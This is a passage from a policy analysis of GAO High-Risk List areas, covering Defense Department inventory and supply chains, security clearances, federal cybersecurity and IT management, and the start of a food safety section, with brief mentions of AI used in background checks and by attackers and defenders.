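The department also lost track of what it shipped. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to GAO's *Defense Inventory*, logisticians could not readily identify the contents of more than half of the 40,000 large containers sent to the region. A senior Army logistics official thought better tracking could have saved $2 billion. Similar trouble in Iraq and Afghanistan left hundreds of pallets and containers waiting at distribution points. GAO therefore widened the area in 2005 to include "asset visibility" (knowing where supplies are) and "materiel distribution" (getting them to the troops).

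### Why the early plans failed

The department received both advice and financial pressure to fix its inventory problems. GAO had issued more than 130 reports on them in 20 years, according to *Defense Inventory* (1992), and Congress cut about $7.5 billion from the department's budgets between 1989 and 1996 to stop it buying stock it did not need.

The department began an inventory reduction plan in 1990, and by 1995 the inventory had fallen from $92.5 billion to $69.6 billion. GAO's *Defense Inventory Management* (1997) attributed much of the reduction to the shrinking of the armed forces, from 2.1 million active-duty personnel to 1.5 million. About half of the remaining inventory was still more than the department needed for current operations and war reserves. The department had also abandoned its strategy of giving all its inventory managers one set of computer systems, and a tracking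 programme due in 1996 had slipped to 2001.

Congress also tried legislation. The U.S. Code's *Inventory management policies* (2016) reprints five provisions on inventory from the 1990s. The most detailed, from 1998, required a plan for tracking everything in transit, with objectives, performance measures, schedules, costs and someone to oversee each action. GAO had to review the plan and then report on whether the department was carrying it out.

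The department delivered the plan six months late. It contained 18 actions, but GAO found in *Defense Inventory* (February 2000) that nobody was accountable for carrying out any of them, and that the department had not estimated their annual cost. Although the Navy had recently been unable to account for more than $3 billion of shipments over three years, the department wrote in the plan that it did not consider its tracking weaknesses significant, given the overall security of its stocks.

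GAO reported in a follow-up, also titled *Defense Inventory* (November 2000), that by June 2000 the department had completed one of the seven actions due by then. The four military services and two defence-wide commands had each drafted a plan. GAO wanted one department-wide plan for monitoring all six, and the department replied that this was not feasible.

In 2005 the department worked with OMB on a new plan for forecasting, tracking and delivery, which GAO described in *DOD's High-Risk Areas* (2005) as a first step towards leaving the list. Six years later, GAO found that only forecasting had a proper corrective action plan, which the department had written because Congress required it.

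### The plans that worked

In October 2009 Congress gave the department 270 days to submit a plan for buying and storing less excess inventory. The law required eight elements in the plan, including a check for forecasts biased towards overbuying and a review of unneeded orders for possible cancellation. It also required GAO to assess the plan within 60 days and its execution within 18 months.

This plan was also more than three months late, but it was much more specific. GAO's *DOD's 2010 Comprehensive Inventory Management Improvement Plan Addressed Statutory Requirements* (2011) counted 30 actions and two numerical goals. One goal was to cut on-order excess, meaning purchases under way that the department no longer expects to need, from 8.5 percent of the money committed to orders in fiscal 2009 to 4 percent by the end of fiscal 2016. The other was to reduce stock marked for reuse or disposal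 from 11.3 percent of the inventory's value to 10 percent by the end of fiscal 2012. Officials in the services called some of the timetable aggressive, and the department had not estimated what extra resources it would need.

The department then followed the work closely. A committee of senior officials received a briefing every quarter and had to approve closing each action, while other leaders reviewed progress every month. Mostly the same staff worked on inventory from 2010 to 2017. They met GAO regularly, and in 2014 GAO gave the department 16 actions and outcomes, later 18, to achieve before the area could come off GAO's High-Risk List.

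By 2015 inventory management had met four of the five removal criteria, according to GAO's *The Nuts and Bolts of DOD Inventory Management* (2015). Federal News Network reported that excess inventory on order fell from $1.3 billion to $701 million over six years. GAO removed inventory management from the area in 2017, then removed tracking and delivery in 2019.

| Plan | Who required it | Contents | Result |
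|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, tracking shipments | Congress, in 1998 | 18 actions, with nobody accountable for them | One of the seven actions due by June 2000 was complete |
| 2005, forecasting, tracking and delivery | No law; the department worked with OMB | Improvements in all three | In 2011, tracking and delivery still had no corrective action plans |
| 2010, excess inventory | Congress, in 2009 | 30 actions and two numerical goals | Off the list in 2017 |
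| 2014, tracking | Congress, in 2013 | 39 initiatives, including later updates | Off the list in 2019, with 34 initiatives complete |
| 2016, delivery | GAO mentions no law | 18 corrective actions | Off the list in 2019, with 10 actions complete |

GAO credits progress in this area with saving nearly $3.7 billion from fiscal 2006 to 2019, or about $262 million a year. Those annual savings equal only about 0.3 percent of the department's inventory, which it valued at $92.9 billion in September 2017.

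### Did the law cause the change?

GAO calls Congress's action critical to winning the commitment of the department's leaders and producing the plans. GAO based this judgment on its own earlier reports and interviews with officials, and it had advised the department throughout.

The timing fits GAO's account less well than it first appears to. GAO reported that on-order excess had already fallen to $940 million by September 2010, two months before the department submitted its plan to Congress, so more than half of the six-year decline came before the plan. Stock marked for reuse or disposal had also dropped from $10.3 billion to $8.4 billion in a year. Unless the total inventory had shrunk below $84 billion, the department had already reached its 2012 goal. The law may have prompted some of this early work, since Congress had passed it a year earlier, but GAO had also recently criticised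 each service's inventory management and recommended changes.

The 1998 law required nearly everything GAO looks for in an action plan, but it failed. The 2016 delivery plan succeeded without any law that GAO mentions, although it came 11 years after GAO added delivery to the area. Congress seems to have been good at getting plans written, since two of the three parts of the area had no full plan until it demanded one. Whether the department then carried out a plan depended more on measurable goals, stable staff and GAO's repeated checks than on whether a law required it.

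Congress repealed both the 1998 and the 2009 legal requirements in August 2018, seven months before GAO removed the area, according to a later edition of the U.S. Code's *Inventory management policies*. The department told GAO in 2021 that it was still monitoring its supply chains in a similar way.

War is a weaker explanation. The Gulf War showed how little the department knew about its shipments, and it responded by renewing the tracking programme that slipped to 2001. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led GAO to add tracking and delivery to the list, but the department took nine years to write a full plan for tracking and 11 for delivery. Winding down those wars could have reduced excess stock by reducing orders, or increased it by leaving the department with parts ordered for operations that were ending.

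New technology helped with tracking. Long-range radio tags let the Marine Corps read tags from 240 feet instead of 30 and cut inventory checks from 12 days to 10 hours. The Navy reported 98 percent fewer missing components when it used tags in attack submarine overhauls. The department closed nine of its tracking initiatives this way. But tagging items doesn't correct forecasts or cancel orders, so the technology explains little of the fall in on-order excess.

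### What GAO required for removal

GAO's undemanding test of progress also helped the department leave the list. By 2017, seven of the 18 items in that test remained, and nearly all concerned measurement, such as better performance metrics and data. For delivery, the department could show progress by proving that it had become better at measuring performance, finding the causes of problems and solving them. None of the seven set a target for how quickly or reliably supplies had to reach the troops.

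One of GAO's examples of progress shows the difference. In December 2017 officials investigated frequent delays to trucks carrying supplies from Bahrain to Kuwait. They found that the delivery standard did not allow enough time for Kuwaiti customs, so they changed it. The change was reasonable and made the figures more useful, but it did not get supplies to Kuwait any sooner.

Narrowing also made the last step easier, because GAO's 2019 assessment covered only tracking and delivery. GAO had removed inventory from its list two years earlier. Inventory was on the list for 27 of the 29 years, and tracking and delivery, which were added in 2005, for 14. GAO warned in 2019 that the department had not dealt with all the risk, and that a recent reorganisation had changed who oversaw supply chains.

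The inventory's value changed little, from more than $91 billion in 2009 to $98 billion in GAO's 2015 review and $92.9 billion in 2017. Comparisons with the 1990s are harder because the definitions and valuations changed. In 1995, for example, the department valued stock marked for reuse or disposal at $299 million, although it had paid about $12 billion for it. The $10.3 billion of excess in 2009 also left out $15.2 billion of stock that the department kept because that was cheaper than disposing of it, or because it might be needed. Even with that stock included, the surplus was 28 percent of the inventory, compared with about 40 percent in 1992. The surplus probably did shrink as a share of the inventory, but the decline started before the 2010 plan.

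### Finances and weapons in the same department

The department's financial management, listed since 1995, and its buying of weapon systems, listed since 1990, are useful comparisons for supply chains because the same secretary of defense and committees of Congress oversaw all three.

The 2009 act that required the inventory plan set a similar requirement for financial management. Section 1003 called for a plan to make the department's accounts ready for audit by the end of September 2017, with regular reports to Congress. The department began full audits in fiscal 2018, and its fiscal 2025 audit was the eighth in a row without a clean opinion. The two requirements had very different results, which is the best evidence that requiring a plan is not enough.

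The biggest difference was probably how much each effort depended on new computer systems. Officials told GAO in 2011 that new systems would help the inventory plan but were not essential to it. This mattered because the Army's new logistics system was already six years behind schedule. A clean audit, by contrast, requires reliable records from across the department, including inventory records, and GAO still lists overhauling the financial systems among the main remaining tasks.

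Supply chains could also improve in pieces. Every cancelled order reduced the excess, and GAO could remove one part of the area while keeping the others. An audit opinion on the whole department is much closer to all or nothing. The Marine Corps and several smaller components have clean opinions, but GAO left its rating of the department's financial management unchanged in 2025.

Problems with weapon systems take longer to correct. A manager who buys too many spare parts can forecast better for the next order, but it may take years to find out that the original cost estimate for a new aircraft or ship was wrong. GAO marked weapon systems as likely to need legislation in its 2025 list but not in its 2019 list, which suggests that it now thinks the department cannot solve the problem alone. GAO also lowered the area's rating in 2025.

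Both areas remain on the list in December 2026. Congress has given the department until the end of 2028 to get a clean audit opinion.

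## Personnel security clearances, removed in 2011 and listed again in 2018

GAO put the Defense Department's security clearances on its High-Risk List in 2005, removed them in 2011 and listed them again in 2018 as part of a broader entry covering the whole government, which is still on the list. The department's supply chains, by contrast, have stayed off the list since 2019.

### What an investigation is for

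A security clearance lets a person see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and the agency sends it to an investigator. The investigator checks the answers against criminal, credit and other records and, for the higher clearances, interviews people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results and decides whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication.

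The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, now does about 95 percent of federal background investigations. In fiscal 2025 it completed 426,400 at the Secret level and 142,800 at Top Secret, according to its acting head's testimony (Overbaugh 2026, *Overbaugh Written Statement*).

Delays keep people out of jobs that the government needs to fill. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The harm is smaller than the waiting times suggest, because about 80 percent of workers can start after a preliminary decision based on quicker checks. That share is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data.

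Errors are less common than delays but can be much worse. In September 2013 a man with a security clearance shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Applicants and managers notice a delay at once, but a warning sign that an investigator missed may not be discovered for years, if ever.

### The first repair

To reduce the delays, Congress set deadlines in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. By the end of 2006, agencies had to decide at least 80 percent of applications within an average of 120 days. Three years later the standard rose to 90 percent within an average of 60 days, with 40 for the investigation and 20 for adjudication. Because the law let agencies leave out the slowest tenth, officials began reporting the average for the "fastest 90 percent" of cases.

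GAO listed the Defense Department's clearances in January 2005, and the department handed its investigations to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, soon afterwards. In early 2006 contractors' employees waited more than a year on average for a first Top Secret clearance. By fiscal 2010 the fastest 90 percent of the department's first clearances took less than 60 days on average. The later figure leaves out the slowest cases and includes the simpler Secret clearances, so the two are not directly comparable, but the improvement was large.

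GAO removed the area in 2011 because, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Back to the Future* (2018), the department and OPM had taken steps to improve timeliness and develop measures of quality. The department had met its time target but had only begun to measure quality. In 2009, GAO had estimated that 87 percent of the investigation reports used to grant one month's new Top Secret clearances at the department lacked at least one required document.

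### The relapse

The share of agencies meeting their time targets fell every year from fiscal 2012 to fiscal 2018. In fiscal 2018, 97 percent of the agencies that GAO reviewed missed the target for initial Secret investigations, HSToday reported.

OPM relied heavily on private investigators, especially the company USIS. In January 2014 the Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS had submitted at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 percent of its total, without the quality review it had promised. USIS settled in 2015 without a finding of liability. If the allegation was correct, skipping these reviews accounted for part of the speed that led GAO to remove the area in 2011.

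Hackers broke into USIS's systems in 2014, and that September OPM let its contracts with the company lapse. USIS had been OPM's largest supplier of investigations, and OPM could not quickly replace the company's investigators.

In 2015 OPM disclosed two break-ins to its systems, in which thieves took vetting files on more than 22 million people. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* reports that the files included Social Security numbers, fingerprints and, in some cases, details of family members, finances and mental health, and that investigators suspected hackers linked to China. The theft made OPM's ageing computers a security concern as well as a cause of delay. In 2016 the president assigned the Defense Department to build a replacement.

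The table shows the number of pending investigations. The 2014 figure comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which credited it to Government Executive, and the 2017 figure from Crowell & Moring. The 2018 and 2024 figures come from ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026), and the 2019 figure from GAO's *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of four senior officials who run the current reform, gives the two latest figures in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

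| Date | Pending investigations |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Nearly 191,000 |
| September 2017 | More than 700,000 |
| April 2018 | 725,000 (the peak) |
| March 2019 | 528,000 |
| September 2024 | Just over 290,000 |
| January 2026 | 98,000 |
| April to June 2026 | More than 152,000 |

Since 2022 the count has excluded reinvestigations and some other cases, about a tenth of the total, so the fall from the peak is slightly smaller than it looks.

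GAO added clearances to the High-Risk List in January 2018 instead of waiting for the next planned update in early 2019. Its main reasons were slow processing, a lack of measures of investigation quality, and insecure computer systems. Federal News Network noted that GAO's account closely resembled its 2005 assessment. GAO relisted the area three months before the backlog peaked, but more than three years after OPM lost its main contractor.

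### The second repair

Congress had already started to move the work back to the Defense Department. Government Executive (2018) reported that the defense act for fiscal 2018 required a phased plan for transferring the department's own cases and allowed the department to hire more people. The transfer grew to include most other agencies' cases, and DCSA took over in 2019.

In March 2018 the council began a wider reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its main change is continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal and other records all the time and alert an official when something turns up. Agencies used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, which left long periods when nobody was checking. DCSA stopped offering nearly all periodic reinvestigations in June 2026.

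The replacement computer system, National Background Investigation Services, has gone much worse. The Defense Department started work on it in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019. After missing that date and several later ones, it paused the project in early 2024. It then decided to modernise the old systems' code and move their data to the cloud instead of building everything from scratch. It now aims to finish by September 2027.

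Czyz (2026), GAO's director for this work, testified in *Personnel Vetting* that the department spent $2.4 billion from fiscal 2017 to 2024, about $1.3 billion of it on keeping the old systems running. The department expects to spend another $2.2 billion by fiscal 2031. GAO found the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, partly because the programme has not identified its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the finish. Programme officials replied that a critical path would misrepresent their flexible way of working. The council's dates support GAO's view, since in the nine months to January 2026 it postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones linked to the system. It now expects to complete the whole reform in 2028, two years late.

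Clearances have nevertheless become faster. The fastest 90 percent of first Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The average rose to 220 days that summer, then fell to 148 in the first three months of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council's new goal is 75 days.

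In its 2025 update, which predates most of this improvement, GAO rated leadership commitment and the action plan as met, and capacity, monitoring and demonstrated progress as partially met. It raised the action plan to "met" because officials had set new time goals and had issued quality measures with targets. They issued those measures in November 2023, 12 years after GAO removed the first entry.

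Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee to lead GAO, chairs the council. If the Senate confirms him, he will be in charge of rating a reform he ran.

### Speed without quality

When GAO removed clearances from the list in 2011, it rewarded faster processing, which it could measure. Nobody had comparable figures for thoroughness, so an agency or contractor under pressure could meet the time target by doing less on each case, and the published figures would show only the faster times.

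For GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), auditors recalculated 305 statistics for seven agencies and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 that measured the speed of the clearance process, 36 were wrong, mostly because of one mistake at DCSA.

Officials were supposed to drop the 10 percent of cases that took longest overall, then average each phase over the remaining cases. DCSA instead dropped the slowest 10 percent separately for each phase. Suppose the opening phase takes 10 days in nine of ten cases and 60 days in the other, but one of the nine is the slowest overall. The correct method keeps the 60-day case and gives an average of 15.6 days for the opening phase. DCSA's method drops it and gives 10. For the General Services Administration, DCSA's method gave an average of 28 days for this phase instead of 36.

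DCSA made this mistake from 2020 to 2024, and it affected 95 percent of the government's completed clearances. During those years, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the process, included the results in reports for Congress and the public. Most of the seven agencies told GAO that the office had never given them feedback on their data.

Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases hides long delays even when officials calculate the average correctly. From April to June 2026, the investigation phase for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days. The council now reports on all cases, which it admits makes the process look slower. But its supplementary report for the same quarter gives the average for the fastest 90 percent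 as 60 days, not the 67 in the main report.

Quality measures exist, but officials told GAO in the 2025 audit that they used the data to judge progress only on timeliness. In the council's 2026 report, the indicators for managing risk are the percentages of people enrolled in continuous vetting. Enrolment matters, but it does not show whether investigators find what they should.

DCSA is now trying to speed up background checks with AI. An official said the AI would make "little tiny decisions" for a person to review, according to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). This may well help, but without a measure of quality, DCSA could not tell whether the AI missed things that investigators used to catch.

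### Meeting a target and having capacity

An agency can meet a time target if it has enough people for this year's cases, but to keep meeting it, the agency must also be able to cope when a supplier fails or demand rises. OPM had enough people for the current year's cases but lacked that ability, and the backlog grew by about 14,000 cases a month between August 2014 and September 2017.

It would be unfair to expect officials in 2011 to have predicted the unusual combination of a contractor accused of fraud and two break-ins. But agencies had been missing more of their targets since fiscal 2012, while USIS was still working, and losing the contractor then caused their performance to collapse.

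The second repair has reduced the dependence on one company, but it has concentrated nearly all investigations in one agency, which still uses the old systems. Continuous vetting is also creating work faster than officials expected. Alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025. The queue of follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, which was one reason the backlog grew again. In September contractors asked DCSA for figures on how it resolves the alerts (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

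### What a removal test should check

Before removing an area like this one, GAO could ask independent investigators to redo a random sample of finished cases and count how often they find something that might have changed the decision. GAO's 2009 finding about missing documents suggests that the Defense Department would have struggled to pass this test in 2011. GAO could also recalculate the agency's main figures from individual case records, as it did in 2025, and include the slowest cases.

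To test its capacity, the agency could estimate how the queue would change over two years if its largest supplier stopped work or if applications rose by a fifth. Bank regulators use similar stress tests. The agency would need a realistic plan for finding more investigators, but it would not need to keep enough idle ones to absorb any shock, which would be expensive. In 2011, such a test would have revealed how much depended on USIS.

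GAO continues to monitor areas after it removes them and relists them if significant problems return. It could relist areas sooner by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a review. If the trigger had been two consecutive annual falls in the share of agencies meeting their targets, GAO would have reviewed clearances after fiscal 2014, when the backlog was about a quarter of its later peak.

These checks would keep some areas on the list longer, including a few that would have stayed fixed anyway. But GAO would not need new criteria, because its existing ones already cover capacity and monitoring.

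## Federal cybersecurity, listed since 1997

Unlike security clearances, cybersecurity has never left the High-Risk List. By January 2025, agencies had dealt with 83 percent of the cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. GAO still rated four of the five criteria for removal as only partially met, the same as in 2023.

### How the area grew

The 1997 entry covered federal agencies' own computer systems. GAO widened it in 2003 to include critical infrastructure, such as energy, communications and financial services, and in 2015 to include the privacy of personal data. The 2003 change made the area much harder to close, because private companies own much of this infrastructure. A department usually cannot tell an electricity company to replace an old server, as it can its own staff.

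Congress responded with the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which required every agency to run a security programme and undergo an independent evaluation each year. In 2014 it updated the law and authorised the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding security directives to civilian agencies. In 2018 it turned part of that department into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which now issues those directives. CISA also helps companies and state and local governments protect themselves, but relies mostly on their cooperation.

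In January 2021 Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House to lead the whole effort. GAO rates leadership commitment as met mainly because of this office. The rating is good evidence that someone is in charge, but it doesn't show much about whether the government is safer.

The White House issued a national cybersecurity strategy in March 2023 and a plan with 69 initiatives that July. GAO found that they lacked cost estimates for key initiatives and measures of outcomes, such as how quickly agencies detect intruders. Without those measures, officials cannot tell whether the initiatives they finish have worked. In 2025 GAO still had three priority recommendations for the office, the kind GAO thinks need attention from an agency's head.

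### What the 83 percent covers

The share of recommendations that agencies have dealt with depends heavily on which ones are counted. GAO counted only those in public reports in 2024 and got a much lower figure. The figure was lower still for public recommendations about a comprehensive national strategy, according to SecurityWeek's *Majority of GAO’s Cybersecurity Recommendations Not Implemented by Federal Agencies*. The table also includes IT management, a separate high-risk area.

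| Recommendations GAO has made since 2010 | Total | Dealt with | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cybersecurity, January 2025 | 4,387 | 3,623 (83%) | 764 |
| All cybersecurity, by January 2026 | 4,441 | 3,848 (87%) | 593 |
| Cybersecurity, public reports only, May 2024 | 1,610 | 1,043 (65%) | 567 |
| Cybersecurity strategy, public reports only, December 2022 | 335 | 145 (43%) | 190 |
| IT management, January 2025 | 1,881 | 1,418 (75%) | 463 |

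The two totals for all cybersecurity and the one for IT management include recommendations that GAO closed even though agencies had not carried them out. There were 132 of these in IT management, but GAO does not give the number for cybersecurity.

GAO restricts the circulation of some security reports because attackers could use the details. These reports can contain long lists of technical fixes. One, on the National Institutes of Health, made 219 recommendations, and the institutes carried out 216. Subtracting the public count from the total suggests that agencies dealt with around nine in ten of the non-public recommendations, although the two counts are eight months apart. Agencies seem to be good at specific technical repairs but much slower at work that needs a plan or cooperation among several agencies.

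The 83 percent is also fairly typical. ExecutiveGov reported that, across all subjects, agencies had carried out 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier.

### Why agencies can finish the work and stay exposed

GAO's recommendations address the weaknesses it finds during an audit, but new ones keep appearing afterwards. Suppose 100 new weaknesses are found in an agency's systems every year, and by the end of each year the agency has fixed 80 percent of everything open. It ends the first year with 20 open weaknesses and the second with 24, and the number then settles at about 25. After ten years the agency has fixed 97.5 percent of the 1,000 weaknesses found, but it is no safer than in the third year, because about 25 are still open and an attacker may need only one.

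GAO's cumulative percentage also tends to rise as old recommendations close, so it is a poor measure of how exposed agencies are today.

Agencies also cause some of the change themselves by adding systems and connecting them to others. GAO wrote that federal systems, including those of the Department of Veterans Affairs, are often highly interconnected and technologically diverse, which makes it harder to identify and protect everything in them. Agencies depend on suppliers too. Better security on the government's own computers would not have prevented the 2014 break-in at USIS, the background-check contractor.

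A system can become less secure even if nobody changes it. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects data today, so an attacker could copy encrypted files now and read them later. Geller (2026) reports in *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* that GAO found agencies were behind in moving to encryption that would resist such an attack.

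Security standards also rise. Agencies used to concentrate on keeping intruders out of their networks, but the government now wants "zero trust", in which systems check every user and device even inside the network. *Information Security* lists 40 open recommendations from a report on zero trust that GAO published on 18 November 2026. An agency that had carried out everything GAO recommended in 2010 would still have this work to do.

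### IT management, where the rating fell

Many security problems start with old computers. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, most of it to run existing systems. In December 2014 Congress passed a law to improve how agencies buy and manage IT, and GAO added the subject to the High-Risk List in 2015.

Between 2023 and 2025, OMB and the agencies carried out 150 of GAO's recommendations in this area, but GAO lowered two of the area's ratings. Leadership commitment fell from met to not met, which GAO attributed to OMB's failure to do its part, and the action plan fell from partially met to not met. The 2014 law required OMB to review high-risk investments and agencies' whole IT portfolios. OMB did not carry out three requirements on the investments, fully met none of the five on portfolios, and had not updated its guidance since 2015.

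Changes in hacking and technology explain little of this, because they did not prevent OMB from holding the reviews. The post of federal chief information officer, which is within OMB, is also not established in law. In 2022 GAO suggested that Congress establish it in law, 22 years after GAO first called for a permanent post.

Agencies did well on a part of the work they could count. By December 2023, 23 of 24 agencies had met their goals for closing and improving data centres, work that had saved $6.6 billion by 2021. They have done much worse at replacing large systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs failed three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system. Outside analysts estimated that its fourth attempt would cost $49.8 billion. By December 2024 the new system was running at six sites, with more than 160 to go.

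Officials also tend to understate the risk of their own projects. Each agency's chief information officer rates the risk of its major investments on the public IT Dashboard. For GAO's report *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, auditors used the agencies' own risk documents to rate 53 investments. They agreed with the official rating for 27, found more risk in 24, and found less in two.

If the officials' errors had been random, auditors would have found about as many ratings too high as too low. The errors were lopsided partly because officials had not updated 21 of the ratings on time, so a project that had fallen behind could still have a reassuring rating. GAO had already recommended that OMB use the ratings to improve its oversight of troubled projects, but OMB had not done so. In April 2026 OMB announced that it would replace the dashboard with a new system but gave no date.

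### The cyber agencies in 2026

GAO's ratings predate large cuts at CISA. In May 2025 the agency had about 3,732 funded positions, and the administration asked Congress to cut them to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026) reported that by August 2026 nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had resigned or lost their jobs.

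For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $2.49 billion for CISA, 13.4 percent below the 2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The request would pay for 2,865 positions, 867 fewer than in 2026, the trade association AFCEA reported. It would end CISA's work on election security and chemical plants and cut the number of its security advisers around the country, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had fewer staff at the end of March 2026 than the request would fund.

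The administration has also promised to rebuild the agency. According to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026), the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said in June 2026 that CISA would refill about 600 jobs and described it as "about half-staffed". If he was right, 2,865 positions would leave it well short of full staffing. Hiring was also slow, partly because recruits were still waiting for security clearances, another high-risk area.

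Acting directors have led CISA since January 2025. In November 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, as director (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). CISA's new strategy, issued in October, sets a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

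Nobody has measured how much the cuts have weakened protection. Companies and state and local officials told a senator that CISA had become less responsive. Democratic members of Congress asked GAO in August to study the effects, and GAO was still deciding whether and when to do so. The cuts are most relevant to the capacity criterion, which GAO had rated as partially met even before they were made.

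### AI in attack and defence

AI helps both attackers and defenders, so its overall effect on the government's exposure is uncertain. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, found that attackers use AI to write more convincing fraudulent messages and to work faster and on a larger scale. Some now use AI agents, which can carry out several stages of an attack with little human involvement. Defenders use AI to find flaws in source code and to examine large amounts of network traffic.

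In the example of the agency with 25 open weaknesses, suppose AI helped people find 200 new weaknesses a year instead of 100. If the agency kept fixing 80 percent a year, it would end up with about 50 open. To get back to 25, it would have to fix 89 percent a year. AI could help with the fixing too, but an agency that has lost a third of its staff may find it harder to start using new tools. AI is improving quickly, so the number of new weaknesses could rise well before the 2027 ratings are out.

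GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so agencies may struggle to choose between defensive tools. The tools can also give attackers new ways in. GAO offered 16 policy options, including human approval for consequential actions that an AI system initiates and a simpler backup for critical functions in case the AI fails.

### A permanent hazard or a failure?

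There is a reasonable case for keeping cybersecurity on the list however well agencies manage it. Attackers look for whatever the defenders have missed, and agencies cannot stop buying software or connecting to suppliers. GAO wrote that "technology and threats are always evolving" (GAO). On this view, the listing marks a continuing danger, and its length does not show that anyone has failed.

But GAO's criteria do not require the danger to end. Flood insurance met all five, even though floods will continue. Agencies could probably meet most of the criteria for cybersecurity while attacks continued if they had enough staff, a strategy with costs and outcome measures, and reliable monitoring, all of which are within the government's control.

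The age of the backlog also points towards failure. GAO made roughly 277 of its cybersecurity recommendations between the 2023 update and January 2025. Even if all of those were still open, at least 487 of the 764 open recommendations, nearly two-thirds, predated the 2023 update. Later changes may have made some of these older recommendations harder to carry out, but they cannot explain why agencies had not carried them out before the update.

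Comparing agencies that face similar attackers would provide better evidence. If a few well-run agencies improved while the others did not, management would be the likelier explanation. If all of them got worse despite adequate staff and prompt repairs, the hazard would be the likelier explanation. GAO could have the same independent team try to break into a sample of agencies every year, using current methods, and record how often the team succeeded and how soon each agency noticed. GAO would need far better access than several agencies gave it for the DOGE audit.

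The number of incidents would be a poor substitute, because an agency that gets better at detecting attacks will report more of them. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity*.

It would be more useful to know how many successful attacks relied on weaknesses that already had a known fix. GAO's November report describes two recent cases that differ on this point, although it does not say that either involved a federal agency. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Strong passwords and a second login check are old, cheap defences. In June investigators found attackers using AI agents to develop and test new ways for malicious software to avoid detection. A well-run agency could miss such software.

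## Food safety and toxic chemicals, listed since 2007 and 2009

Federal agencies can make food producers and chemical manufacturers follow safety rules, though they mostly cannot tell private companies how to secure their computers. Overseeing AI developers would be similar to regulating food and chemicals, since officials would also be checking what private companies make. GAO put food safety on the High-Risk List in 2007 and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) work on toxic chemicals in 2009, and neither area's ratings changed between 2023 and 2025.

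Fifteen agencies oversee food, and none leads the others. EPA is mainly responsible for chemicals, but Congress gave it more work than its staff could finish on time.

### Fifteen agencies and at least 30 laws

Two agencies do most of the food safety work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80 percent of the food supply, including fruit, vegetables, dairy products and most seafood. The Agriculture Department's inspection service oversees meat, poultry, catfish and processed egg products. The division can be odd, as with eggs. In November 2024, FDA recalled 10,800 packages of eggs from a facility that had tested positive for salmonella, but the Agriculture Department would have been responsible for processed egg products.

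Other agencies play smaller roles. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigates outbreaks, EPA limits pesticide residues, Customs and Border Protection inspects imports, and the National Marine Fisheries Service examines seafood for companies that pay for it.

The two main agencies also work under different laws. The meat and poultry acts, which Congress has not substantially revised in decades, require the Agriculture Department to inspect every carcass. FDA has to inspect high-risk domestic facilities only once every three years, and other domestic facilities once every five. A senior Agriculture Department official told GAO in December 2024 that the carcass rule might be worth revising, partly because newer technology could do some of the work. Until Congress changes the law, the department cannot move inspectors from low-risk carcasses to riskier work.

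The department has also been slow with rules it can change itself. It has not updated its standard for salmonella in ground beef since 1996, and it has no pathogen standards for ground pork.

Six common pathogens make about 10 million Americans ill each year. Researchers from the Agriculture Department and elsewhere estimate that all foodborne illness costs $75 billion a year in medical care, lost work and early deaths. Better coordination would prevent only some of it. GAO considers the US food supply one of the safest in the world. It argues that the divided system makes oversight inconsistent and wastes resources, which is easier to show than an effect on illness.

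### What the 2011 food safety law changed

FDA used to mainly respond to outbreaks. The FDA Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011, required companies to look for hazards in their own facilities and control them before anyone fell ill. It also widened FDA's power to suspend a facility's registration when its food could cause serious illness or death.

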